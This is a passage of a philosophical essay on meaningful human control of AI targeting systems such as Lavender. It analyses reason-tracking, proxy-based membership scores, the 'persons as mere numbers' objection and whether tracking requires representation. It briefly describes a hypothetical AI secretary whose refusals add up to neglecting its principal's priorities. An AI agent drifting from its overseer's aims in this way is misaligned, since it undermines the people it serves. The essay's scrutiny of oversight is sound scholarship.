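Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also left unclear which reasons a process must track. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, the reason for which someone acts, from a normative reason, a fact that counts for or against the action. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) gives the example of Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. That belief and desire are her motivating reason, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella.

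Alida could be wrong about the weather or about what counts as a reason, for example by failing to see that rain is a reason to take an umbrella. Officers can make both kinds of mistake. They may wrongly believe that a house is empty, or know that a family lives there and not think it matters much.

Several writers have taken the tracking condition to concern people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake because the condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain why people with irresistible addictions, for instance, lack control over what they do. An addict who takes a drug has a motivating reason, namely a desire for the drug and a belief that taking it will satisfy that desire. But the addict cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it. If acting on motivating reasons were enough for control,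 the addict would have control.

On Veluwenkamp's reading, a targeting process must respond to facts about the people it may kill, which do not include a superior's impatience. If tracking instead concerned the reasons that people happen to act on, the Lavender officers tracked them very well when they lowered the threshold to satisfy their superiors, since a stronger desire for targets produced more of them. An army could also gain control by caring about fewer things, because its process would have fewer reasons to track.

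One of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples seems to support the other side. They imagine a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. Surely she is responsible for the attack, and a theory that denied her control would give her an excuse.

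But Veluwenkamp's reading need not excuse her. Fischer and Ravizza ask whether a mechanism is able to respond to good reasons, and it can have this ability without always using it. The commander understands the reasons against the attack, and if she had heeded them, the weapon would have stayed on the ground. Her case differs from that of an officer whose process would have produced the same strike no matter what anyone in it could notice about the victims. On this view, a process can track reasons that its members ignore, provided they have a real opportunity to recognise those reasons and doing so would change the outcome.

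Veluwenkamp's reading creates a different difficulty. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, meaning they are reasons for a particular person. For example, I may have a reason to visit my mother because she is *my* mother. Others are agent-neutral and apply to everyone, as when the reason for the visit is that it would produce some happiness. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone should maximise happiness, so all moral reasons are agent-neutral.

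Suppose every reason is a reason for everybody, and people also expect the tracking condition to help identify who is responsible when a system causes harm. They would have to find out whose reasons the system tracks, but the operator's reasons would be the same as the designer's, so the answer would be "everyone's". Veluwenkamp illustrates the general problem with a rule that a system is under control if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. Minimizing casualties may be a good goal, but the rule does not help us find the person who must answer for an unjust killing by the system.

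He sees three possible responses for defenders of the condition. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility they started from. Or they could use tracing instead of the tracking condition to assign responsibility. He thinks the third is the most plausible.

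*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers another reply, based on roles. A person hands a task to an AI system as a supervisor, an employee or the holder of some other role, and that role makes certain reasons binding on them. A norm of confidentiality may rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it binds a researcher as a member of a particular institution. If the system tracks reasons that come with a role, it tracks the reasons of whoever holds that role. Baum and colleagues accept that this limits the theory to cases in which someone holds such a role.

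In armed forces, at least some of the relevant reasons belong to particular roles. The legal duty to take precautions, for example, falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack. The reply works less well when many roles carry the same reason. An analyst, a data scientist who chooses training examples, the officer who sets a threshold and the commander who approves the strike all have a reason not to help kill a civilian. Listing their roles doesn't establish what each of them understood and could have prevented. That is a question for tracing, so Veluwenkamp's third option seems the simplest for targeting. The tracking condition then only has to test whether the process responds to the reasons that really hold. These include the reason against treating persons as mere numbers, if it is a good one, even if no officer in the chain of command has ever thought about it.

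### This strike and the whole campaign

Reasons also differ in how far they are from the action. Baum and colleagues credit Mecacci and Santoni de Sio with a scale that runs from near ("proximal") reasons to distant ("distal") ones. A driver who steers right may do so to leave the motorway, to get home, to go to bed early and to do well at work the next day. The first reason is close in time to the turn and explains little else, while the last is remote from it and explains much of what the driver does that evening. Plans, values and institutional norms are usually towards the distant end.

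This scale is independent of the distinction between motivating and normative reasons. The driver may be wrong that this is the right exit or that an early night would help at work.

A system can respond well to immediate reasons and badly to a person's broader plans. A partly automated car may brake, merge and give way whenever there is reason to, and still fail to respond to the driver's plan of getting home safely rather than quickly. Baum and colleagues think the problem is worse for AI agents that take many small actions. They imagine a software secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group, who regards teaching students as one of her main duties. Each refusal makes sense because the slot is taken or the topic is minor. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on students, who tend to ask at short notice, and no single refusal would have alerted her to the pattern.

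Strikes can add up in the same way. A thousand strikes could each comply with a limit of five predicted civilian deaths, like the one in Gaza, and together be expected to kill as many as 5,000 civilians. Nothing prompts an officer reviewing a single strike to ask whether the campaign's aims justify that total. Conversely, a government may set humane limits for a war, and its forces may still bomb a house that a family moved into the night before.

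A targeting process therefore has to track both kinds of reason, and different people can usually respond to each. Only someone who looks at the individual case shortly before the attack can respond to the arrival of a family. Governments and senior commanders set the purpose and limits of the campaign, and they may have to build these into the process in advance, which Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. A careful officer at the last step cannot correct a campaign whose overall limits are wrong, nor can good limits make up for a last step that nobody takes seriously.

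### Testing a membership score

Suppose a program rates how likely someone is to belong to an armed group, using features like those reported for Lavender, such as frequent changes of phone and address. If the person were a baker instead of a fighter but all of these features were the same, the score would also be the same, because the program's inputs would not have changed.

This shows that the score responds directly only to the proxies. It does not yet show that the score fails to track membership, because any method that relies on evidence would give the same result. A human analyst who read an identical file on the baker would also reach the same conclusion. Nozick's conditionals are a fairer test because they let the evidence change with the facts. Applying them means considering what the person's records would have looked like if his role had been different.

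The answer depends on why he has those records. Consider four men whom the program scores on their changes of phone and address.

| Person | Actual score | Score if his role were different |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter who keeps changing phones and addresses to avoid surveillance | High | Low |
| Fighter who changed both because bombing drove him from his home | High | High |
| Civilian who changed both because bombing drove him from his home | High | High |
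| Fighter who keeps his old phone and stays at home | Low | Low |

Only the first man's score tracks his role. The program wrongly labels the third man a fighter and misses the fourth, who is one, so an ordinary accuracy check would count both as errors. It would count the second man as a success because he is a fighter and the program labels him one. But the program would have given him the same label if he had been a baker, just as the wolf program would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Some of the people whom Lavender's checkers counted as correctly identified may have been like him.

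Mass displacement can make a score unreliable, just as papier-mâché barns make it hard to recognize real barns by sight. In a quiet year, a man who moves house every few weeks might well be hiding from someone, and a score based on his movements might track whether he is a fighter. Once most of the population has fled, the same score no longer does, because civilians are also moving often. Retraining the program on wartime data might help, but only if fighters still behave differently from everyone else in some way that the data capture.

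Courts have met a similar problem. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) start with a case in which an eyewitness who is right about 70 percent of the time says that a bus that caused harm belonged to the Blue Bus Company. The law accepts her testimony. In the usual contrasting case there is no witness, but the company owns 70 percent of the buses in the area. The probability is the same, yet courts are reluctant to find the company liable on that basis. *Sense and “sensitivity”*, a law article on the same debate, explains that courts are reluctant because statistical evidence is not sensitive to the truth. If another company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said something different, but Blue Bus would still own 70 percent of the buses.

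A membership score falls somewhere between witness testimony and market-share evidence. It uses data about the individual, but as a sign of belonging to a group whose members tend to be fighters. The score works like testimony for the man who changes phones to avoid surveillance, but like market-share evidence for the two displaced men, because their scores would be the same whatever they had done.

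Michael Pardo thinks that the law should care about "safety" instead of sensitivity, a view that Enoch and Spectre (2019) respond to in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*. Roughly, a belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, given how the person came to hold it. The question is then whether a civilian could easily have had a score this high, rather than whether the score would have been lower for a civilian. In a population where most people have recently moved, a civilian easily could, so a score that relied heavily on movement would do badly on either test.

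Even a score that tracked membership perfectly would cover only part of what matters. A fighter would have the same score on an evening when he is alone as on one when his children are asleep in the next room. The process can respond to the children only through something other than the score, such as a separate estimate of who is in the house, and that estimate would itself have to depend on whether they are there. The neighbourhood averages that officers reportedly used in Gaza would fail this test, because they would have been much the same whether or not a particular family had left.

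The same test applies to the human check, which for B., one of the Lavender officers, meant confirming that a junior suspect was a man. A man would pass this check whether he was a fighter or a civilian, so in the cases B. described, a person took part in every decision without making the process more sensitive to whether the target was a fighter. To make it more sensitive, the reviewer would have needed evidence that would probably not have existed if the man had been a civilian, such as a recording of him giving orders to other fighters, and enough time to examine it.

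## What is wrong with treating persons as mere numbers

According to step 2 of the argument from moral reasons, a targeting process must respond to the reason against treating persons as mere numbers. Critics often object that military AI treats people this way, but they don't always mean the same thing, and some versions of the objection would no longer apply if the software were better.

In *When Algorithms Decide Who is a Target*, Kozlovski (2024) criticizes the use of Lavender for treating persons as mere numbers. He objects that officers treated mistakes "statistically" and that the software reportedly counted civilians in fractions, when "there is no such thing as half a person". He thinks that even a later version that was right 100 percent of the time would not solve the problem.

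Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, made a similar charge against autonomous weapons. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) first asks whether such weapons can follow the law of war at least as well as people do. It then argues that even if they can, they should not decide who dies. In Heyns's view, they reduce people to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code", whereas limits on force are "not simply a numbers game" because they also protect the value of each individual life. This objection concerns "the manner of targeting", so it applies even to lawful targets.

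Heyns does not object to machines under meaningful human control. He requires human deliberation somewhere in the process leading to an attack, though not necessarily before every shot. He holds that killing by machine violates dignity because meaningful human control is missing, while the argument from moral reasons uses the wrong of treating people as numbers to show that control is missing. Supporting step 2 with his argument would be circular, so step 2 needs an account of the wrong that does not assume a lack of control.

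### Four complaints

The charge can contain at least four complaints:

- Errors: the system marks too many people wrongly.
- Proxies: the system judges people by signs such as changes of phone, instead of by what they have done.
- Summing: planners add and subtract lives as if one person could replace another.
- Justification: nobody considers the person as someone to whom the attackers owe a justification.

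Writers often make several of these complaints at once. In *Lavender Unveiled* (2024), for example, Agenjo objects within a few paragraphs to Lavender's 10 percent error rate, its conversion of people into probabilities and the lack of any deliberation about the individual. Readers who think the error rate was acceptable, or that engineers will reduce it, may then wrongly conclude that they have answered all three objections.

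The complaints rest on two kinds of reason. An outcome reason concerns what is done to whom, and a manner reason concerns how people reach the decision. Suppose an examiner guesses a student's essay mark from earlier work, without reading the essay, and the guess is exactly right. The student can still complain about how the examiner arrived at the mark, though not about the mark itself. More accurate targeting software can answer the complaint about errors, which rests on an outcome reason. The complaint about justification rests on a manner reason and would remain however accurate the software became.

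Campaigners have often objected to how autonomous weapons would make life-and-death decisions. Human Rights Watch, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, maintains that this objection would stand even if the weapons made no errors. In *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complains that such a weapon senses a person only as data points. But a heart monitor also senses a patient as data points, and nobody thinks this degrades the patient. The complaint must therefore be about what people do, or fail to do, with the data.

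### A system that never errs

Suppose that a support system identified every fighter correctly and never marked anyone else. There would then be no complaint about errors.

Most of the objection to proxies would also no longer apply. If the system would still have been right had the facts been different, its proxies would be good evidence, and a man on its list would be in much the same position as one whom a careful analyst had identified.

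Even a system that never made a mistake would need a definition of who counts as a fighter, and it would apply a bad definition as consistently as a good one. One of the Lavender sources asked whether the category includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong to it. Kozlovski concludes that Lavender creates a truth about who is an operative rather than tracking one. This is too strong for clear cases, since a man who commands a rocket unit is a fighter however the software classifies him. For borderline cases, though, "100 percent accurate" has no meaning until somebody decides where the boundary lies, which amounts to deciding who may be killed.

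In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka also objects to judging people by statistics, arguing that a person facing a grave decision deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me". She goes too far when she adds that probabilities give no information about any individual case. A doctor who learns that nine in ten patients with your test result have an infection has learned something about you, and would be negligent to ignore it. But the doctor has not yet examined you or decided what to do. Susienka is right that statistics alone leave out a person who uses the evidence to decide about you, so her objection belongs with the complaint about justification.

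### Adding up lives

John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) is a well-known defence in moral philosophy of the complaint about summing. Taurek imagines that you own a life-saving drug. A man named David needs all of it to survive, while five other people could each survive on a fifth of it. All six are strangers to you. Most people think you should save the five, but Taurek would flip a coin, because this gives each of the six an equal chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

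Taurek would choose differently if the six were valuable objects in a fire. He would save five instead of one because five are worth five times as much to him. He thinks people matter in another way, because things matter to them. He is concerned with the loss *to* the individual, not the loss *of* the individual. If the five die, each of them loses a life, but nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Similarly, if many people have minor headaches, none of them has a migraine as a result.

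Some philosophers therefore refuse to add up different people's claims. *Don't Count on Taurek* explains that they appeal to the "separateness of persons", the idea that adding together harms to different people ignores the boundaries between them and treats them as mere objects. If they are right, a planner who totals the expected dead has already treated those people as mere numbers.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that we already understand sums of suffering within one life. A person may reasonably judge fifty headaches to be worse than one migraine because they would suffer more, although they never feel all fifty at once. Parfit sees no reason why such a sum should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. He also argues that David may keep the drug if it is his own, because people may give some priority to their own lives, but that this permission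 does not extend to a stranger deciding between David and the five. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, likewise argues that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive.

Taurek was writing about whom to rescue, but his view has an alarming result when applied to whom to kill. Suppose an officer can attack the same fighter in either of two places, one with a single bystander and the other with ten. If numbers do not count, the officer may as well flip a coin. Critics of Lavender want numbers to count, because they are appalled partly by how many people died.

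So the wrong cannot lie in counting the dead. But Taurek's concern for the loss to each person exposes a mistake people can make after counting. A Lavender source said that officers went ahead without knowing that the machine was right about a person, because "statistically it's fine". On this reasoning, the correct strikes make up for the mistaken ones. But if the army kills a baker by mistake, he gains nothing from the fact that it correctly identified nine other men.

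Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between price and dignity. Anything that has a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person has dignity and cannot be replaced. This view allows counting, since one can prefer fewer deaths because each person is irreplaceable, but it implies that choosing the smaller total does not cancel what one owes to the people who still die.

Treating persons as mere numbers would remain a problem even if the system never erred, because a strike on a correctly identified fighter could still kill the neighbours. The same objection applies to a commander who calculates the expected deaths by hand, so it is not specific to software.

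### What attackers owe the people they attack

Kant also held that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. According to an ICRC blog post, opponents of autonomous weapons invoke this idea when they say that a machine treats its victims as mere objects. To assess this claim, we need to know how anyone could kill an enemy without treating him as an object.

In his 1972 essay *War and Massacre*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that even extreme hostility is compatible with treating someone as a person, provided that something about that person justifies it. Firing at a man who is throwing grenades at you meets this condition, but firing at his wife and children to distract him does not, because they are no threat to you. Without such a justification, Nagel writes, violence becomes "a purely bureaucratic operation".

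Nagel connects this with whether the attackers could justify the act to the victim. A soldier might truthfully tell an enemy, "It's either you or me." But nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that it was necessary to incinerate them to give their government an incentive to surrender. Nagel calls the proposal tentative and admits that a utilitarian might say even this if the benefits were great enough. He responds that this would really be a justification to the world at large. He thinks that doing something terrible to a person puts you in a special relation to them, and that you may have to justify the act in terms of that relation.

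Nagel's test gives different results for different victims of a targeting list. Attackers could tell a man who launches rockets that they are attacking him because he is firing at their towns. Telling him that his score was 83 would not justify killing him, although the score might be evidence that he is firing. They could tell a baker with the same score only that they made a mistake, and whether that excuses them depends on how carefully they checked. They might tell the first man's neighbour that they found no way to stop him without endangering her, but only if they had looked for one.

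Nagel also discusses bombing a village of 100 people, where the attackers believe 20 are guerrillas. Killing most of the villagers would probably kill most of the guerrillas. He doubts that the other villagers' deaths would be a side effect, because the attackers did not try to tell the two groups apart. A list that is 90 percent correct is far more selective, but the baker on the list does not die as a side effect either, because the attackers aimed at him.

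If the system never erred, there would be a true justification for attacking every fighter on its list. The only thing missing might be a person who had considered that justification. Susienka thinks this absence matters in civilian life. She argues that "recognition respect", the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents, requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of a grave decision. That means endorsing the decision for the particular person it affects, aware of what it will do to their life. A patient who is refused life-saving treatment loses something if nobody has done this, even if every expert would agree with the software.

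Susienka sets war aside, and her argument relies on the special duties that doctors have to patients, judges to defendants and citizens to one another. Officers have no such relationship with the people on a target list. Nagel's view can partly supply one, because he thinks the attack itself creates a relationship. But an enemy fighter can still claim much less than a patient. Attackers do not owe him a hearing or an explanation. At most, he can claim that somebody should have considered whether there was good reason to kill *him*.

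Heyns compares autonomous weapons to the mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and judges have to impose the sentence. Even people who accept capital punishment in some cases may object to this, since nobody can consider whether a particular convict should be spared. The comparison also fits a decision-support system if everyone above a threshold becomes a target and the approving officer has no real choice.

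Having a choice matters because the law permits some killings that a decent person might still refuse to carry out. Heyns recalls Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943. Stigler could lawfully have shot it down and would have earned a medal, but he escorted it to safety. Even a perfectly accurate list that marked the bomber as a lawful target would not have settled whether he ought to attack it.

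### Respect through lower risk

Kantian premises can also support the use of these systems. In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published by The Strategy Bridge, C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel at the US Army War College, accepts that morality requires respect for persons. He thinks that people preserve this respect when they themselves decide whether to act on a support system's output, and that an army can show respect even when a machine makes all the decisions.

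Pfaff borrows a principle from the philosopher Arthur Applbaum. If a policy sometimes benefits a person and never disadvantages them, those who follow it can be understood to act for that person's sake. Pfaff argues that if software made strikes more precise and prevented killings out of rage or fatigue, without putting anyone at greater risk, using it would show respect for everyone affected, even though no human considered them individually.

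This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that respect always requires a decision about the individual. But "never to their disadvantage" is a demanding condition, and a fall in total deaths is not enough to meet it. Suppose that an army's old method would kill 100 civilians out of 100,000, with each facing the same 1 in 1,000 risk. A new system would kill only 50, but all of them would come from a group of 5,000 people whose phone habits resemble those of fighters. Their risk would rise tenfold, to 1 in 100. Halving the number of deaths is a strong reason to use the system, but the army could not tell those 5,000 people that it had adopted the system for their sake.

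Pfaff's condition may also fail if greater precision leads to more strikes. An army that can find ten times as many targets may put more civilians at risk even if each strike is safer than before.

### Nine residents and an estimate of 2.7

The fractional estimates reported from Gaza show how the four complaints are related. Suppose a fighter is in a house where nine civilians normally live. Phone data suggest that 30 percent of the area's residents remain, so the software multiplies nine by 0.3 and estimates that 2.7 civilians are at home. The officer may strike if the estimate is five or less. Assume for simplicity that a strike kills everyone in the house.

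The estimate of 2.7 civilians is compatible with very different situations. If each of the nine decides separately whether to leave, with a 70 percent chance of having gone, the chance that all nine have gone is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4 percent. If they are a family who move together, there is a 70 percent chance that no civilians are in the house and a 30 percent chance that all nine are.

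| | Each stays or leaves independently | The family moves together |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated civilians at home | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Chance that no civilians are home | 4 percent | 70 percent |
| Chance that more than five are home | 2.5 percent | 30 percent |
| Average deaths if the officer relies on the estimate | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average deaths if the officer finds out who is home and strikes only if there are five or fewer | 2.5 | 0 |

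An officer who relies on the estimate will strike in both situations. If the family moves together, the strike has a 30 percent chance of killing nine people, almost twice the permitted number. Watching the house first, for instance through a few hours of drone video, could show who is still there. This would make little difference on average if the residents moved independently, but it would prevent every civilian death if they moved together. Families probably tend to flee together, so watching the house is especially valuable.

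The mistake is to rely on a neighbourhood average when someone could find out who is in the house. If the nine are at home, the attackers cannot honestly tell those nine people that they did what they could to avoid killing them. The average may still be accurate. Across 1,000 such houses there would be about 2,700 civilians in either situation, so checking the software's totals would reveal no error. The fraction is not insulting in itself either, since a hospital can expect 2.7 births a night without disrespecting anyone.

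Manner reasons and outcome reasons often support the same action. An officer who feels obliged to justify the strike to the people inside has a motive to check who is there, which can save lives. The legal duty to take feasible precautions is another reason to check. But if checking were impossible and the fighter was about to launch a rocket, relying on the estimate could be defensible, because the officer could explain why the strike could not wait and why nobody had checked.

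### Counting, artillery and the word "dignity"

The most obvious problem with the objection is that the law requires numbers. Heyns acknowledged in his 2013 report to the United Nations that proportionality requires attackers to measure the expected harm to civilians. A commander who refused to estimate how many people would die, on the ground that people are not numbers, would be reckless.

But the same report notes that proportionality often calls for qualitative judgment, which an estimate can inform but not supply. A fixed limit of 15 civilian deaths for any junior militant comes close to replacing that judgment, because an officer can approve a strike without asking whether killing this particular man is worth up to 15 other lives. Step 2 can therefore allow counting and rule out only decisions in which nobody considers anything else.

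A second difficulty is that people have long killed without regard to individuals. Artillery crews rarely know whom their shells will hit, and human analysts can compile a careless target list without any AI. In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, Lim (2019) makes a similar point against the view that only a killer with emotions can kill respectfully. Soldiers in battle rarely have time to reflect on the gravity of each killing, and their emotions can make things worse. He cites the American helicopter gunner in Iraq who in 2007 mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. Lim suggests that if respect requires the right feelings, a ban on autonomous weapons might also amount to a ban on human soldiers.

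The complaint about justification does not depend on feelings, however, because an officer can consider without emotion whether there is a good reason to attack someone. Officers who review a list in an office are also often under less pressure than soldiers under fire, so we can reasonably expect more thought from them.

Artillery is a harder case, but it often differs from a list of names. A crew that shells an enemy battery attacks the soldiers there for what they are jointly doing, and could give any of them that justification. A man on a list is targeted individually, perhaps at home with his family, because of a claim about him, so the attackers need grounds that concern him. Some shelling also fails Nagel's test, as does a human-made list that nobody checked. The objection therefore applies to careless people as much as to software, though software can produce far more names than reviewers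 have time to check carefully.

Other critics think that talk of dignity adds nothing. Pfaff quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who finds no tradition in war of granting enemies a dignified death. Lim quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who asks why being shot by a machine is worse than being bludgeoned or burned. Both are right that death by algorithm need not be more horrible than other deaths, but the complaint about justification concerns the decision, not what the victim experiences. Lim doubts that only experience matters. He points to the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero seems to be demeaned even though he does not know that his whole life is a television programme.

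*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that one bioethicist has called dignity a "useless concept", but it keeps the concept and ties it closely to sparing civilians. In one example, an officer must capture a position to prevent atrocities. She can send soldiers who are unlikely to harm civilians, or machines that are even less likely to. The paper concludes that respect for dignity requires her to send the machines. Even if this expresses contempt for the enemy fighters, contempt is, according to the paper, a lesser wrong than failing to protect civilians.

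If dignity meant only the protection of civilians, it would add nothing to the complaint about errors. But even if a system never erred, a person on its target list could still object that nobody had considered him, which suggests that there is more to dignity. One can state this objection without using the word "dignity". *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* recommends an argument of this type to campaigners partly because it is less open to "technological fixes". That may make the argument useful in a campaign, but support for its truth has to come from judgments about cases, such as the mandatory death penalty, and people who do not share those judgments will find it weak.

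### How much weight the reason has

Heyns's United Nations report holds that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, this consideration is overriding, and no level of technical competence could justify letting them do so. This is hard to accept if the alternative kills many more civilians. Nagel is less rigid in practice. He allows that in extreme circumstances people may have no choice but to do something terrible, but insists that "it does not become all right".

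Support systems seldom force this choice. An army can use the most accurate software available and still have someone consider each person it identifies. This takes time, which usually means fewer strikes per day. Officers who skip this step are therefore usually doing so for speed, not to protect civilians. The main exceptions are emergencies, such as when a rocket crew is about to fire.

Step 2 therefore holds in a narrower form than its wording suggests. Before attacking a person, someone should consider whether they could honestly give that person a reason for the attack. This is one moral reason among others, and an urgent need to save lives can outweigh it. Because tracking need not be perfect, a process might still meet the tracking condition if officers skipped this question in an emergency, but it could hardly do so if they skipped it for thousands of people to meet a demand for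 targets.

Testing for a manner reason also differs from testing for an outcome reason. For an outcome reason, such as the presence of children, one imagines different facts at the target. For a manner reason, one imagines a different process and asks whether the strike would have gone ahead if nobody had considered this man as an individual. On B.'s account of Lavender, it would have, as long as the target was male. An army could require a signature before every strike, but an officer can sign without thinking about the man at all, so the signature would show only that someone had approved the strike.

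## Whether tracking a reason requires representing it

Step 3 of the argument from moral reasons is that nothing can track a reason without representing it. There are many kinds of response between merely reacting to something and recognising it as a reason, and step 3 is more plausible for some kinds than for others.

### Four ways to respond to a child

Suppose the commander of a rocket unit lives in a house where his young daughter is often at home. Her presence is a moral reason not to bomb the house. A targeting process can respond to that reason in four grades:

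- Covariation: what the process does changes with the presence or absence of the child.
- Representing the fact: the process has an internal state that stands for a child being in the house.
- Representing the reason: the process has an internal state that stands for her presence as counting against the attack.
- Appreciation: someone or something in the process grasps why her presence counts against the attack.

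A very simple process could covary with a reason without representing it. A camera measures the height of whatever enters or leaves the house, and a program takes the house off the target list while anything between 90 and 120 centimetres tall is inside. If nothing else of that size lives nearby, the house comes off the list when the girl is at home and returns to it when she leaves. But the program has no state that represents a child, and it would also take the house off the list if a goat of that height were inside.

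A better program might combine the camera footage with school records and phone calls, and record whether a child is in the house. This program represents the child's presence or absence, but it need not treat her presence as a reason for restraint. If the commander usually eats with his daughter, the program could use her presence to predict his and move the house up the list.

A third program subtracts points from the value of a strike when a child is present, and weighs the remainder against other factors. It represents the child's presence as counting against the attack. But it does not understand why children matter, since it would subtract the same points for a red roof if its designers had listed red roofs alongside children. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes a person in a similar position, who recognises moral reasons, gives them weight and acts on them,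 perhaps by following a rulebook, without understanding any of it.

An officer who appreciates the reason knows that the girl has a life of her own to lose, so he can see that the same reason applies in a case the rulebook doesn't cover, such as a house whose generator powers the incubators in the clinic next door.

A process can also have a later grade without an earlier one. Semler imagines a person who knows that pain is a reason not to do something but has trouble reading pain in other people's faces. Similarly, an officer with an outdated map may fully understand why children matter and still approve a strike on a school.

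### Thermometers and Huckleberry Finn

The camera program looks like a counterexample to step 3, because it responds to the child without representing her presence as a reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain tracking as covariation, which counts against the objection that the program isn't really tracking. They want the combined behaviour of people and machines to "covary with moral reasons", and they compare tracking with the way the mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature of a room and an investment fund follows a stock index. The thermometer does this without a concept of temperature, and the fund can do it without anyone forming an opinion about the companies it buys.

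*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) distinguishes a reason *why* someone acts from a reason *for which* they act. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is a reason why they missed it, but not a reason for which they missed it, since they never weighed it up. If they see a doctor because they keep oversleeping, it is a reason for which they act. The girl's presence is a reason why the camera program takes the house off the list, but not a reason for which it does so, and covariation requires only a reason why.

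One could reply that a thermometer does represent temperature. On some philosophical theories, a state represents something if it reliably indicates that thing and has the function of indicating it. The camera program would then represent the child and, since its function is to prevent the attack, perhaps even represent her as counting against it. This reading would protect step 3 from the counterexample but weaken step 4, the claim that support systems do not represent reasons, because any support system with a working rule to spare children would then represent one. If "represent" has a more demanding meaning, step 4 is more plausible, but the camera program is a counterexample to step 3. The argument from moral reasons needs a single meaning on which both steps are true.

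People, too, can respond to a reason without believing that it is one. Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who travels with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he sets out to turn Jim in. But when two men hunting for runaways ask who is on his raft, he can't do it, and he misleads them. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves moral credit because his time with Jim has led him to see Jim as a person, and this moves him to help even though he never concludes that it is a good reason to do so.

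Huck's case shows that someone can respond to a moral reason while holding moral beliefs that point the other way. It is weaker evidence that he can do so without representing the reason at all. Huck knows that Jim thinks of him as a friend, and he feels reluctant to betray him. That reluctance may represent Jim's humanity as a reason against betrayal, although Huck takes it for weakness. Huck is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people must *judge* something to be a reason to respond to it. The thermometer is the better counterexample to step 3.

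### Situations nobody foresaw

A defender of step 3 might point out that the camera program would miss the girl on the day her father carried her in on his shoulders. Fischer and Ravizza require that a person's recognition of reasons form an understandable pattern, which gives this objection some force. The camera program spares the house for a girl who is 118 centimetres tall but not for her sister, who is 122. Nobody who saw children as a reason against the attack would treat the sisters differently because of their heights.

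Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give an example from the Falklands War of 1982, in which a British naval defence system reportedly classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly. The Exocet was made in France, an ally of Britain. The type of missile stopped being a good sign of which side had fired it when Argentina used the Exocet against Britain.

Testing can find some of these faults, but probably not all of them. Suppose that 20 yes-or-no facts could matter morally to a strike, such as whether a child is present, whether anyone is trying to surrender and whether an ambulance is outside. These facts can combine in about a million (2^20) ways, so a team that tested 10,000 combinations would have covered less than 1 percent. If the team knew that the program handled each fact separately, a few dozen tests might be enough. But they could learn this only by studying how the program works,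 not from a list of its correct answers.

Representation is useful because it can give designers grounds to expect good behaviour in situations they have never tried. They would have such grounds if a program had a state that stood for the presence of a child, whatever evidence indicated it, and that state always counted against an attack. These grounds matter because the tracking condition requires a process to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive. There are also other ways to get them, such as a navy using a program only against missiles over open sea, where there are no children.

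Step 3 is therefore false as a general claim. When the reason is something like the presence of a child, its defenders can show only that a process that does not represent the reason is unlikely to keep responding to it well when circumstances change. This is still a serious weakness in war, where circumstances change constantly and an enemy may change them on purpose.

### Whether rules can capture morality

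In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons that might seem to give step 3 more support. They wanted objections that better technology could not answer. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post by John Danaher, sets out the first argument as follows:

- Premise about machines: an autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
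- Premise about morality: moral judgment is not codifiable.
- Conclusion: autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

The premise about morality owes much to *Virtue and Reason*, a 1979 essay by the philosopher John McDowell. Following Aristotle, he holds that generalisations about how to behave are true "only for the most part". He argues that any set of rules, however subtle, will seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. For example, a rule against bombing any house with a child inside may seem to need an exception if the men in the house are about to fire a rocket at a crowded school. That exception may need its own exception if soldiers could reach the house in time to stop them, and so on. Even philosophers who believe in moral principles often say that people need judgment to apply them.

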